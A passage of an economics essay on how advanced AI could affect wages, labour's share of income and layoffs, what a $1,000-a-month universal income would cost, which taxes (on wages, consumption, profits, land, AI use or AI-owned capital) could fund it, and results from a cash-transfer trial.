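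The assumption that capital is in unlimited supply is probably the most doubtful one in 2026. In the example, wages end up lower than they started if the price of machine time rises by more than about 17%. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by assuming that capital is limited. AI companies are short of chips, some memory chips cost ten times what they did in early 2025, and the Federal Reserve has raised interest rates. These conditions could all be temporary, and Caselli and Manning's model compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it doesn't cover the years in between.

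A higher average wage doesn't protect any particular person either. If ten workers earn the same wage, and nine get a 20% raise while the tenth's wage falls to zero, the average rises by 8%. The model guarantees only that at least one type of worker gains, and it allows for some types whom nobody would hire at any wage. Caselli and Manning propose taxing the winners' wages to pay the losers, which they say requires no tax on robots.

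Workers can also change occupation, and all of them would gain if they could do so freely. Manning's *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, a set of slides for a Bank of England event, shows that in the United States from 1980 to 2012, the number of people in each occupation changed hugely, while relative pay changed only modestly. This suggests that people do switch, or at least that young people avoid shrinking occupations. But a 55-year-old translator may not have time to change occupation.

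Caselli and Manning also consider robots that are identical to people or better. Labour is no longer scarce, because anyone can build more of it. In their model, wages and prices both fall to zero, which they describe as an economy of total abundance. Real income would be zero divided by zero, and they acknowledge that studying how an economy gets there would require a different kind of model.

### When machines can do everything

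In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can fully replace people, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines. The French economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments redistribute. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right about the future.

The argument depends on whether capital and labour are complements or substitutes. Hammers and hands are complements. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, but more hammers make a pair of hands more valuable. When capital complements labour, investors who build more of it drive down their own returns and raise wages. When the two are substitutes, a new machine does work that a person could have done, so the number of machines can grow without a shortage of workers to use them.

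Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements in this sense and above 1 for substitutes. The table shows what happens when machinery per worker rises tenfold, under a standard production formula in which labour starts with 60% of income.

| How easily machines replace people | Output | Labour share | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 1.6 times as high | 94% | 2.4 times as high |
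| Well (elasticity 2) | 3.5 times as high | 32% | 1.9 times as high |
| Perfectly | 4.6 times as high | 13% | Unchanged |

Even in the bottom row, workers don't get poorer, but they get none of the growth. They would get poorer if better technology also made each machine cheaper to run, because no employer would pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have so far been rather poor substitutes for American workers. That would explain why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for so long. They expect advanced AI and robots to move the economy from the top row towards the bottom one.

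People without jobs then depend on the capital they own. According to the essay, the richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half hold 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computer chips. The Gini coefficient for income is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person gets everything. The essay argues that it could settle around 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The American figure is 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

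In practice, rich people save more and get better returns, partly because they can invest in companies before they go public. The wealth gap would keep growing. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic's public offering in 2026 weakens this point a little, although early investors had already made most of the gains by then.

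#### Objections

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share may rise a lot but doubts that it will reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he writes that this could happen only if people had no comparative advantage in any task, or if the return on capital stayed high enough forever to persuade savers to keep adding more. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because machines become obsolete sooner. If savers want a 5% annual return and a $100,000 robot loses 10% of its value each year, the robot has to earn $15,000 a year. If it loses 30%, which is one estimate for AI chips, it has to earn $35,000. Once new robots can't earn that much, people stop adding to the stock, and capital's share might settle at 60%, 70% or 80%.

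Albrecht is right that the essay moves too quickly from a rise in capital's share of income to a share of 100%. But the difference matters more in economic theory than it does to the worker on $12,000. If 70% of income went to capital, labour's share would be half its present size, and people without jobs would get none of it.

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) passes on the objection that if AI makes capital as plentiful as air, nobody can charge for it, so capital's share of income falls to zero. The blog presents this as a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows that Trammell and Patel's argument assumes robots stay valuable as they multiply. That is plausible while people still want things that more robots can provide, and less so after that.

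A third objection is that people will always want some things from other people, such as live music. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human work could push labour's share towards 100%, because the supply of people is fixed while machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. He thinks this is unlikely, though. Land, patents and historical artefacts are scarce too, and armies, lawyers and advertisers can always use more machines to compete with each other. Time is also limited, so an evening at a concert means giving up some machine-made entertainment that may be far better. The whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector now makes up 1.1% of GDP, and its wages make up less than 0.6%.

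Trammell notes that wages could rise even as labour's share of income approaches zero, because people would still be relatively better at some things than at others. He also thinks wages could fall to zero. If wages rose while labour's share shrank, a worker who only wants to buy more than before would be fine, but nearly all wealth, and much of the influence that comes with it, would still be in a few hands.

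### Why competing firms might cut too many jobs

Long before machines can do everything, firms could replace workers so fast that the firms themselves end up worse off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which a firm saves money by replacing workers, but sales fall because displaced workers have less to spend. The firm keeps all of the savings, while the lost sales are spread across every firm in the industry.

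This example uses the parameters from one of the paper's examples, scaled to a wage of $100 a day. AI does a worker's tasks for $30 a day, which saves the firm $70. The displaced worker recovers $30 a day from other work or benefits and so loses $70. Half of that would have been spent on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 a day in sales. With seven equal firms, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $5 of that. Each further job is harder to automate, so a firm stops when the added cost of automating another job exceeds the saving.

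| | Share of jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | $0 | $100.00 |
| What would be best for the seven firms together | 35% | +$6.13 | $75.50 |
| What each firm does on its own | 65% | +$1.63 | $54.50 |

Owners and workers would both be better off in the middle row. But no firm will stop at 35%, because a firm that held back alone would give up the savings and still lose the sales that its rivals' cuts destroy. More competition makes the problem worse, and a monopolist would choose the middle row. Relying on competition to pass savings on to buyers therefore has a drawback, since the same competition can speed up the loss of wages.

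In this model, a UBI raises everyone's standard of living and supports firms' sales, but it doesn't change how many jobs firms cut. Employed and displaced workers receive the same amount, so a firm that cuts another job still saves $70 and loses $5. Each of the seven firms cuts 65% of its jobs with or without the payment. If higher sales attract new firms, the share rises to 67.5% with 14 firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that their conclusion applies to this kind of payment, not to every version of UBI.

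Payments only to people who lose their jobs work differently, because they reduce the damage from each lost job. If wage insurance raised displaced workers' recovered income from $30 to $65, each firm would automate slightly more, 67.5% of jobs, but the best rate for all firms together would rise to 52.5%, halving the gap. Worker shareholding also narrows the gap, but even if workers received all the profits, firms would automate about 61% of jobs, against a best rate of 35%. A tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate, because whatever maximises profit before the tax also maximises it afterwards. Only a tax on automation itself closes the gap completely, and in the example it would be $30 a day for each automated job.

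In the basic version of the model, output is fixed, so when spending falls, firms sell the same quantity at a lower price. Anyone who still has an income can then buy more, but the model's measure of welfare counts dollars and misses this gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge the omission when they discuss more productive AI. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht made a related objection to an earlier account of an AI layoff spiral, which claimed that the spiral had no natural brake. He argued that prices are the brake, because people buy more when prices fall. That is a reasonable point about one industry, but it helps less if the people who would like to buy more have lost their incomes.

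The model also has no central bank, which in reality would cut interest rates if layoffs reduced spending across the economy. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, firms in the example would still automate about 61% of jobs, and the best rate would still be 35%, so the gap would narrow only slightly. The two economists expect the trap to show up as mass layoffs and falling profits, and they acknowledge that displacement hadn't reached the necessary scale when they wrote. In late 2026 the United States has the opposite problem, with AI investment adding to demand and pushing up prices.

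### What has happened to jobs and pay so far

American statistics show a modest rise in productivity, a record low labour share and little unemployment.

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% higher than a year earlier |
| Real hourly pay including benefits, third quarter | 0.7% higher than a year earlier |
| Labour share, third quarter | 52.7% |
| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% |
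| Change in number of jobs, November | −6,000 |
| Size of the labour force, November | 1 million smaller than a year earlier |

The first three rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and cover businesses outside farming. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly rates vary a lot. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and about the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year. So far AI has not produced the kind of growth that would make a universal income easy to afford.

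Workers' real pay rose less than a third as fast as output per hour. The labour share is the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had been falling for years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

The other 47.3% includes profits, interest, rent and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. That cost grows when firms buy computers that lose value quickly, so owners gain less than the fall in labour's share suggests. Still, labour's share fell over the year even though the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 1.8%, so the prices firms received must have risen by more than 1.8%.

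More recent pay figures look worse. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that hourly wages grew by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%. The average hour of work therefore bought slightly less than a year before. This measure leaves out benefits, which helps explain why it differs from the official third-quarter figure.

Analysts had expected about 90,000 new jobs in November. Unemployment fell anyway, because 178,000 people left the labour force and the rate counts only people who are looking for work. Anthropic's policy framework ties its measures to the unemployment rate, so it could miss people who lose a job and give up looking for another. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who sees the same report as good news because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, so employers can't find people to hire. The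 shrinking labour force is consistent with both explanations, and could also result from retirement and lower immigration.

Some firms say they are replacing people with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite news reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and named AI as a main reason in over half of the cases. In February 2026 Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and Dorsey predicted that most companies would come to the same conclusion within a year. Ten months later, the national figures show no sign of such widespread cuts. The layoffs are a tiny part of a workforce of roughly 170 million, and executives may prefer to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

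A national average can also hide losses among particular groups, and layoff counts leave out young people who never get hired. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 Stanford working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen as an early sign that AI is hurting entry-level workers most.

Lists of jobs exposed to automation have been poor guides in the past. Manning tested Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known ratings of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. Between 2012 and 2017, employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher ratings, but the ratings explained less than 2% of the differences in employment growth, and pay in those occupations rose slightly faster than elsewhere. This was before modern AI models, which can do far more of the work in the listed jobs.

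Some investors and economists are confident that mass joblessness will never come. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" in an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on in May. His firm invests in AI companies, which would suffer if people came to fear for their jobs. Manning, who has less at stake, argues that past forecasters counted the jobs that machines would take but missed the jobs that appeared when people spent the money they saved from lower prices. The new jobs are hard to spot because most are in old occupations and spread thinly across the economy.

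History and the figures for 2026 support his argument. But it requires prices to fall and people to remain better than machines at enough of the things that customers then want. Neither is certain. Even if both happen, the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones who benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a long-established finding that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings. Someone whose pay drops from $60,000 to $45,000 still counts as employed in the statistics, but needs prices to fall by a quarter to be as well off as before.

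## What a universal income would cost and who could be taxed

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year. That is about 10.5% of the country's output, which was running at $30.7 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It is about an eighth of national income, which leaves out the $5.1 trillion needed to replace worn-out buildings and machines. The economy has grown since then, so both shares are now slightly lower.

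*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts all American taxes at about 25% of output. To pay for a universal income while keeping every existing programme, governments would have to collect about 42% more than they do now.

### Gross and net cost

Most adults would both receive the payment and pay towards it. Suppose five people have incomes averaging $95,000, about national income per adult, and a flat 12.6% tax on those incomes covers their payments.

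| Income | Extra tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $30,000 | $3,789 | $12,000 | +$8,211 |
| $60,000 | $7,579 | $12,000 | +$4,421 |
| $100,000 | $12,632 | $12,000 | −$632 |
| $285,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 | −$24,000 |

The payments add up to $60,000, but only about $24,600 moves from one person to another. A government could reach the same result with a negative income tax, which would send money only to the three people who gain, and the programme would then look less than half as large in the budget. But each of the five would still lose 12.6 cents of every extra dollar they earn, on top of existing taxes. The net cost of about $24,600 is what the payers lose, but the gross cost of $60,000 is the better guide to how far tax rates have to rise.

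Replacing existing benefits would lower the bill, mostly at the expense of poor households. If 40 million adults each receive $12,500 a year in food aid, housing support and other help, cancelling those programmes would save $500 billion, about 15% of what the universal payment costs. Each of those adults would lose $500 a year, because the universal payment is $12,000, while an office worker who never needed help would gain several thousand dollars. Parents can lose much more, because existing benefits often rise with the number of children and this payment doesn't. A single parent who now gets $20,000 of help would lose $8,000 a year. Letting people keep whichever is larger, their current benefits or the new payment, would protect them, but the government would then save much less.

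### How far AI companies' revenue would go

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. If the American government took all of it, including what foreign customers paid, each adult would get $400 a year, or 12 days of the universal income. A tax on the two companies' profits would raise almost nothing for now, because both made operating losses.

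*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) attributes a suggested levy of about 3% on AI model revenue to Dario Amodei. On $108 billion of revenue, the levy would raise $12 per adult each year. If revenue reached $1 trillion, it would raise about $110. To pay for the whole programme, AI sales would have to reach $108 trillion a year, about three and a half times US GDP.

These sums look small because most of the benefit from AI is expected to appear in the output of the firms that use it. The next table assumes that AI makes the whole economy larger and that governments collect a fraction of the extra output. The lowest fraction, 14.5%, is the effective federal tax rate on corporate income that *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) takes from a government audit office. The middle one is the current ratio of all taxes to output.

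| Economy larger by | Government collects 14.5% | 25% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $70 a month | $120 | $160 |
| 10% | $140 | $240 | $310 |
| One third | $460 | $790 | $1,040 |
| 100% | $1,370 | $2,370 | $3,130 |

The figures are monthly payments to each adult. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, output is about a third higher, and governments could pay $1,000 a month if they collected a third of the increase. But in that scenario the whole increase goes to owners of capital, so the first column is the better guide to what the present tax system would raise. Some of the extra output would also be needed to replace computer chips as they wear out or become obsolete.

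Growth makes a fixed payment easier to afford. If the economy were a third larger, $1,000 a month would cost 7.9% of output instead of 10.5%. But a payment that rose with average incomes, so that recipients kept up with everyone else, would still cost 10.5% of output no matter how much the economy grew.

### Wages

Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes suit an economy in which AI gradually takes over from people. They divide the change into stages.

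| Stage | Main tax base | Supporting taxes | Taxes on AI that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's economy | Wages | Consumption, capital | None needed |
| AI displaces most labour, but people still do most of the consuming | Consumption | Capital | Taxes on AI and robot services sold to final consumers |
| AI systems produce most output and also absorb a growing share of it | AI-owned capital | None | Taxes on computing hardware and robots |

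Wages are the obvious place to start, since employees' total compensation was $15.8 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. A tax on wages alone would have to take another 21 cents of every dollar to pay for the universal income.

That gets harder as the labour share falls. If labour receives a share L of income, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

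L / (1 + εL),

where ε measures how much less people work when the tax on their pay rises. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when labour receives 60% of income and 37% when it receives 45%. At a labour share of 10%, it is 9.5%, less than the universal income costs, and collecting that much would require a tax rate of 95%. No sensible government would go near these limits.

The federal government starts losing tax revenue as soon as AI displaces workers. It collects about $9,200 in payroll tax on a $60,000 salary, counting the employer's half, and about $5,000 in income tax if the worker is single. Suppose an AI service costing $20,000 does the job instead. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, corporate tax at 21% recovers about $9,400 of the lost $14,200. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to customers, the government recovers nothing from it. *Taxing Artificial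 Intelligence* (2026) notes that payroll taxes pay for retirement and healthcare programmes, so this money would shrink as more people came to need it.

### Consumption

A tax on everything people buy would have to be about 16% to pay for the universal income, since consumption is roughly two-thirds of the economy. Exempting a third of consumption, such as rent and healthcare, would raise the rate to about 24%. A consumption tax alone hits poor people harder because they spend a larger share of their income, but the payment more than makes up for it. At the 16% rate, someone who buys $25,000 of goods pays about $4,000 in tax and receives $12,000. For someone with no other income, the tax reduces the value of the payment by raising prices, so $12,000 buys what about $10,400 bought before.

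Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax during the first stage of the transition because it doesn't penalise saving. At a 25% rate, $125 buys $100 of goods, so the tax has the same effect as taking a fifth of people's wages and existing wealth. People pay the same rate whether they spend now or in thirty years. A tax on the return to saving builds up over time. At 5% a year, $1 grows to $4.32 in thirty years, but to only $2.81 if the state takes 30% of each year's return. People may then save less, leaving less money for investment.

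The argument depends on assumptions, such as that people can borrow freely, and some prominent tax economists would tax capital income anyway. Consumption taxes also become harder to collect at high rates, because people buy off the books or do more for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that if governments can't raise consumption taxes far enough, a tax on ordinary returns to capital becomes worthwhile as a second choice.

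### Profits and capital gains

American corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and another $206 billion in the third, at annual rates, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This six-month increase is more than five times the annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Taxing it at the 21% corporate rate would raise about $460 a year for each adult.

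A cash-flow tax is meant to tax only the part of profit that is rent, by letting a firm deduct the full cost of an investment at once. At a 50% rate, a firm that buys a $100 machine immediately gets $50 back from the tax authority. If the machine brings in $105 a year later, the firm pays half and keeps $52.50. That is a 5% return on the $50 it put in, the same as with no tax, so the machine is still worth buying. If the machine brings in $150, it is also still worth buying, and the state receives $75 for its $50. Nearly all of that $25 gain comes out of rent.

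Such a tax requires the state to share losses as well as profits, and governments dislike sharing losses. High profits are also not always rent. If nine out of ten AI companies fail, the prospect of profits like the tenth's may have persuaded people to invest in all ten.

Shareholders usually pay capital gains tax only when they sell. An AI founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes nothing on the gain while holding them, and can borrow against them instead of selling. In the United States, heirs generally don't pay tax on gains from before the owner's death. Vinod Khosla's proposal to tax capital gains like wages would therefore miss much of the growth in AI wealth unless it also closed these gaps. The revenue would also pay for the income tax exemption he proposes, leaving nothing for a universal income.

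### Land and energy

Economists like taxing land because nobody can move it abroad or make less of it to avoid the tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, add that data centres and factories need land. But they cite an estimate from Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Taxing away all of that income would raise less than $400 a month for each adult.

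A realistic tax would raise less. If a plot earns $10,000 a year and buyers want a 5% return, it sells for $200,000. With an annual tax of 2.5% of its value, buyers will pay only about $133,000, because they now need 7.5% to cover both the tax and their return. The tax then raises about $3,300 a year, not the $5,000 it would have raised at the old price. Sam Altman's 2021 calculation started with $30 trillion of American land, on which this tax would raise about $150 a month for each adult. His 15% allowance for lower land values was probably too small. Assessors must also value the plot separately from the building on it, or the tax will discourage construction.

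Growiec and colleagues also discuss taxing energy. Electricity meters already record how much a data centre uses, so an energy tax would be easier to collect than a tax on robots. But it would apply equally to a hospital's electricity unless the law singled out AI.

### AI use

A token tax is a tax on the use or sale of AI model output. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most detailed case for one. They would charge it in the customer's country, not where the AI company has its data centre. They would exempt smaller AI companies, and possibly all AI companies until AI profits become very large.

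To stop companies from under-reporting tokens, Irwin and colleagues propose three checks. The cloud company that runs the model would first compare its own records with the developer's. If that didn't settle the matter, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produces its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the last check would work today, and companies would resist it most. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers would avoid all three checks.

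It isn't clear that a tax on AI needs to count tokens. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* criticises the token taxes proposed by the businessman Mark Cuban and the politician Mallory McMorrow because a token is an internal accounting unit that a company can redefine. A tax on AI sales needs only the invoices, and Korinek and Lockwood say existing sales taxes or value-added taxes could handle it. Irwin and colleagues object to a rival proposal, a tax on computation, arguing that computation per answer falls as models improve while the number of tokens stays the same. A stable number of tokens would help a tax of a fixed amount per token, but theirs is a percentage of the bill, and the bill for a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year.

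Who pays the tax matters more. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would tax only final consumers, so that the tax doesn't distort how businesses produce things. Taxing an AI system that handles insurance claims would push insurers towards costlier methods, whereas taxing insurance policies raises money without affecting how insurers handle claims. But AI displaces workers mainly when businesses use it. If businesses are exempt, a student pays the tax on a chatbot subscription while an insurer that has replaced a thousand clerks with AI doesn't. Exempting businesses would also reduce revenue. About three-quarters of Anthropic's sales go to fewer than 12,000 large customers, so a 3% tax that excluded them would raise at most about $6 an adult, half the earlier figure.

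*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* therefore favours taxing businesses' use of AI, both to replace lost payroll tax and to make firms think harder before they cut jobs. The case is strongest if firms automate too much, as they did in the model in which each firm ignored the sales that other firms lost because of its layoffs. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a tax on robots or computing can steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but they expect this to stop working once labour has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, finds that a government should start taxing AI when office and professional workers begin to consider manual jobs, which could happen once AI becomes good enough at their work.

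A token tax may raise little revenue in the long run. Growiec and colleagues argue in their survey that AI software is easy to copy, while the chips and robots it runs on are not. Once AI can do all essential work, hardware becomes the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to its owners. A software tax then raises a shrinking share of income and a hardware tax a growing one. They discuss collecting the hardware tax before anyone can hide the hardware, by auctioning a limited number of permits to build chips and robots and sharing the proceeds among citizens. Their framework mostly leaves out competition, though, and a developer that kept a monopoly on the best model could go on earning large profits from software.

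### AI that owns the capital

Korinek and Lockwood's final stage is more speculative. AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, hold all the capital and reinvest most of what it earns. Taxes on wages and consumption then miss most of the economy, so the state has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less to harvest later.

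Suppose the stock of capital is worth $100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. The state taxes the whole stock at the end of each year, and people live on the proceeds.

| Annual tax on the stock | People receive in the first year | Ten years later | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.80 | $20 | $335 |
| 10% | $12 | $26 | $121 |
| 16.7% | $20 | $20 | $20 |

In the basic model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year. The best rate doesn't depend on how productive AI is. The tax applies to everything the AI owns, so in the example it takes about a quarter of the year's growth. If capital grew by only 5% a year, the tax would take 84% of that growth.

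The 4% rate depends heavily on how willing people are to wait for higher consumption. When Korinek and Lockwood assume that people are less willing to wait, the best rate in an economy like the one in the table is about 11%. People who have just lost their wages would have good reason to prefer the higher rate. The model also assumes that the AI's owners obey the tax law.

### Whether AI profits could pay for everything

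Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become for a tax on its profits alone to pay for a transfer of 11% of GDP, about the same size as the universal income above. The model divides the economy's work into tasks machines can do, 42% of the total, and tasks that need people. It assumes that running costs absorb 60% of what AI earns. Nayebi calculates that at the present effective tax rate of 14.5%, AI would need to be 5.6 times as productive as existing automation on the tasks machines can do. If the public captured a third of the profits, 3.2 times would be enough.

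Nayebi concludes that governments can gain a lot by raising their share of automated capital's profits from a low level to a moderate one, and less by going on to full public ownership. The direction is convincing, but the numbers are too optimistic. In the model, 60 cents of every dollar that automated capital earns goes on costs, and the government takes 14.5% of the remaining 40 cents, or 5.8 cents. The government could collect the 11% of GDP needed for the full payment only if automated capital earned 190% of GDP, which is impossible, but Nayebi's formula doesn't cap this share at 100%. On the model's own assumptions, today's tax rate could never raise more than 5.8% of GDP, or about $550 a month for each adult, however productive AI became. A government that took a third of the profits could fund the full payment, but only if automated capital earned 83% of GDP.

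At the present tax rate, funding a smaller transfer of 5% of GDP, or about $475 a month, requires AI to be 3.3 times as productive as existing automation. If the public captures a third of AI profits, the requirement falls to 1.9 times. Nayebi leaves out all other taxes, so the model tests whether AI profits alone could fund the transfer, not whether a country could afford a universal income.

### Low prices or taxable profits

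Nayebi also finds that a universal income is easier to fund when a few companies dominate AI, because they make larger profits for the state to tax, but stresses that this is not an argument for monopoly. The table shows why, using the earlier market after AI has cut the cost of each unit from $60 to $40, with the state taking a third of profits.

| Market | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit before tax | Tax revenue |
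|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $70 | $450 | $900 | $300 |
| Two firms | $60 | $800 | $800 | $267 |
| Four firms | $52 | $1,152 | $576 | $192 |
| Full competition | $40 | $1,800 | $0 | $0 |
| Full competition and a $5.50 sales tax | $45.50 | $1,485 | $0 | $300 |

The first four rows show the conflict between cheap goods and large payments out of AI profits. The last row shows how a sales tax could avoid it. Under full competition, a $5.50 sales tax raises as much as a one-third tax on the monopolist's profit, and buyers still pay far less than the monopolist would charge. Shareholders lose the $600 they would have kept under the monopoly.

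People too poor to buy the product might prefer a heavily taxed monopoly, since they gain only from what the state hands out. If the state took the monopolist's entire $900, they would get three times as much. But a sales tax of $30 a unit in a competitive market would also raise $900 at a price of $70, the same revenue and price as a monopoly whose whole profit went to the state. So a government doesn't need a monopoly to raise money in this market, but it does need the political will to put a visible tax on shoppers, which is often harder than taxing a large company.

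### Profits in one country, lost jobs in another

Suppose an insurer in Portugal replaces a clerk who cost $25,000 a year with an $8,000 service from an American AI company. Portugal loses the tax on the clerk's wages. It can tax the insurer's $17,000 saving, unless competition forces the insurer to pass it on through cheaper policies. The $8,000 leaves the country, and any profit on it is taxable in the United States or wherever the AI company reports it. If the United States used that tax to pay its own citizens, the clerk would get nothing. Sharing the money worldwide would hardly help for now, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue is less than $20 a year for each adult on Earth.

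AI companies have some choice over where they report profits, because they can place patents and software in a low-tax country and charge their other branches for using them. Nayebi compares official corporate tax rates of 9% in the United Arab Emirates and nearly 30% for large firms in Japan, and warns that countries competing for data centres may offer to tax them lightly. Growiec and colleagues think a universal income paid for by taxing capital would probably need international coordination for the same reason. They also note that when foreigners own the AI, measured inequality within the country importing it can fall, because the richest beneficiaries live elsewhere.

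Portugal could require the insurer to withhold part of the $8,000 as tax before sending the rest abroad. A 10% tax would raise $800. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* favours this kind of tax because it is collected as the money crosses the border. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would raise nothing here, since the insurer is a business. This weakens their claim that the token tax would help countries without AI companies of their own, although it would still raise money from Portuguese consumers who buy AI directly.

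The United States may retaliate against any such tax. Irwin and colleagues note that it threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed the revenue of American digital companies. They suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its data protection law, because a large market is harder to pressure. That would do little to help a poor country outside such a group, and its call centres may be among the first to lose work.

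A country needs less help from abroad to collect a consumption tax, because it can collect the tax from shops and service providers at home. This is the best option for a country that can't tax foreign AI companies, but it raises money only while people have money to spend. If AI destroys many of a country's jobs and most of the savings go to foreign shareholders, the country's consumption will shrink, and it will need a share of the tax that other countries collect.

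## What cash payments did in trials and lasting programmes

A universal income of $1,000 a month would cost the United States about a tenth of its output. The closest test of what that sum does for recipients is a trial that Sam Altman helped to start. He called for giving people "enough money to live on" in a 2016 blog post, according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). OpenAI later paid $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, through a non-profit called OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

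### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; working paper, revised January 2026) reports on a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago. Their household incomes were no more than three times the poverty line. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, to spend as they liked. The other 2,000 got $50 a month as a comparison group. The last main survey reached 96% of participants, which is very high for a study of this length, and the researchers also had employers' payroll reports for most of them.

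| | Comparison group | Effect of the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63% | 4.1 points lower |
| Hours worked a week | 30.3 | 1.3 fewer |
| Hours worked a week, participant and partner together | 40.7 | 2.5 fewer |
| Own yearly income, without the payments | $33,500 | about $1,800 lower |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | $48,200 | about $3,200 lower |
| Household's reported monthly spending | $4,169 | $284 higher |

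Households in the $1,000 group received $11,400 a year more than the others. They worked less and earned about $3,200 less, or 28 cents for each extra dollar they received, so they ended up about $8,200 better off. The estimated fall in employment was 2.3 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using payroll records alone. Payroll records miss most gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

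Most of the change came from people who had no job, not from people who dropped a second job. The average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the comparison group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. Recipients were more likely to look for work, but they applied for fewer positions. Their jobs were no better on any of the measures the researchers tried, though supporters of cash payments hope that people will use the extra time to find better ones. Their average hourly wage was 13 cents lower, a difference that could easily be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but hardly more likely to start one. They spent most of the extra time on leisure.

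It is hard to say whether a lasting payment would reduce work more than this temporary one did. The fall in work grew over the three years but seemed to shrink towards the end, when recipients looked harder for jobs. This suggests that a payment with no end date would reduce work more. But under the usual theory, people who see a payment as temporary should save most of it, and these recipients would have saved about 90% and spent only $95 more a month. They saved almost nothing, so they may have behaved much as they would have with a permanent income.

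Whether the lost work matters depends on whether employers need it. In 2022 and 2023, wages for low-paid Americans were rising fast, and when someone worked an hour less, most of that hour's output was lost. Vivalt and colleagues estimated the lost tax revenue at about 4 cents for each dollar paid out. If there are ten applicants for every job, someone else takes the job a person gives up, and output hardly changes. The trial couldn't test this, because 1,000 people are too few to affect the job market in Dallas or Chicago.

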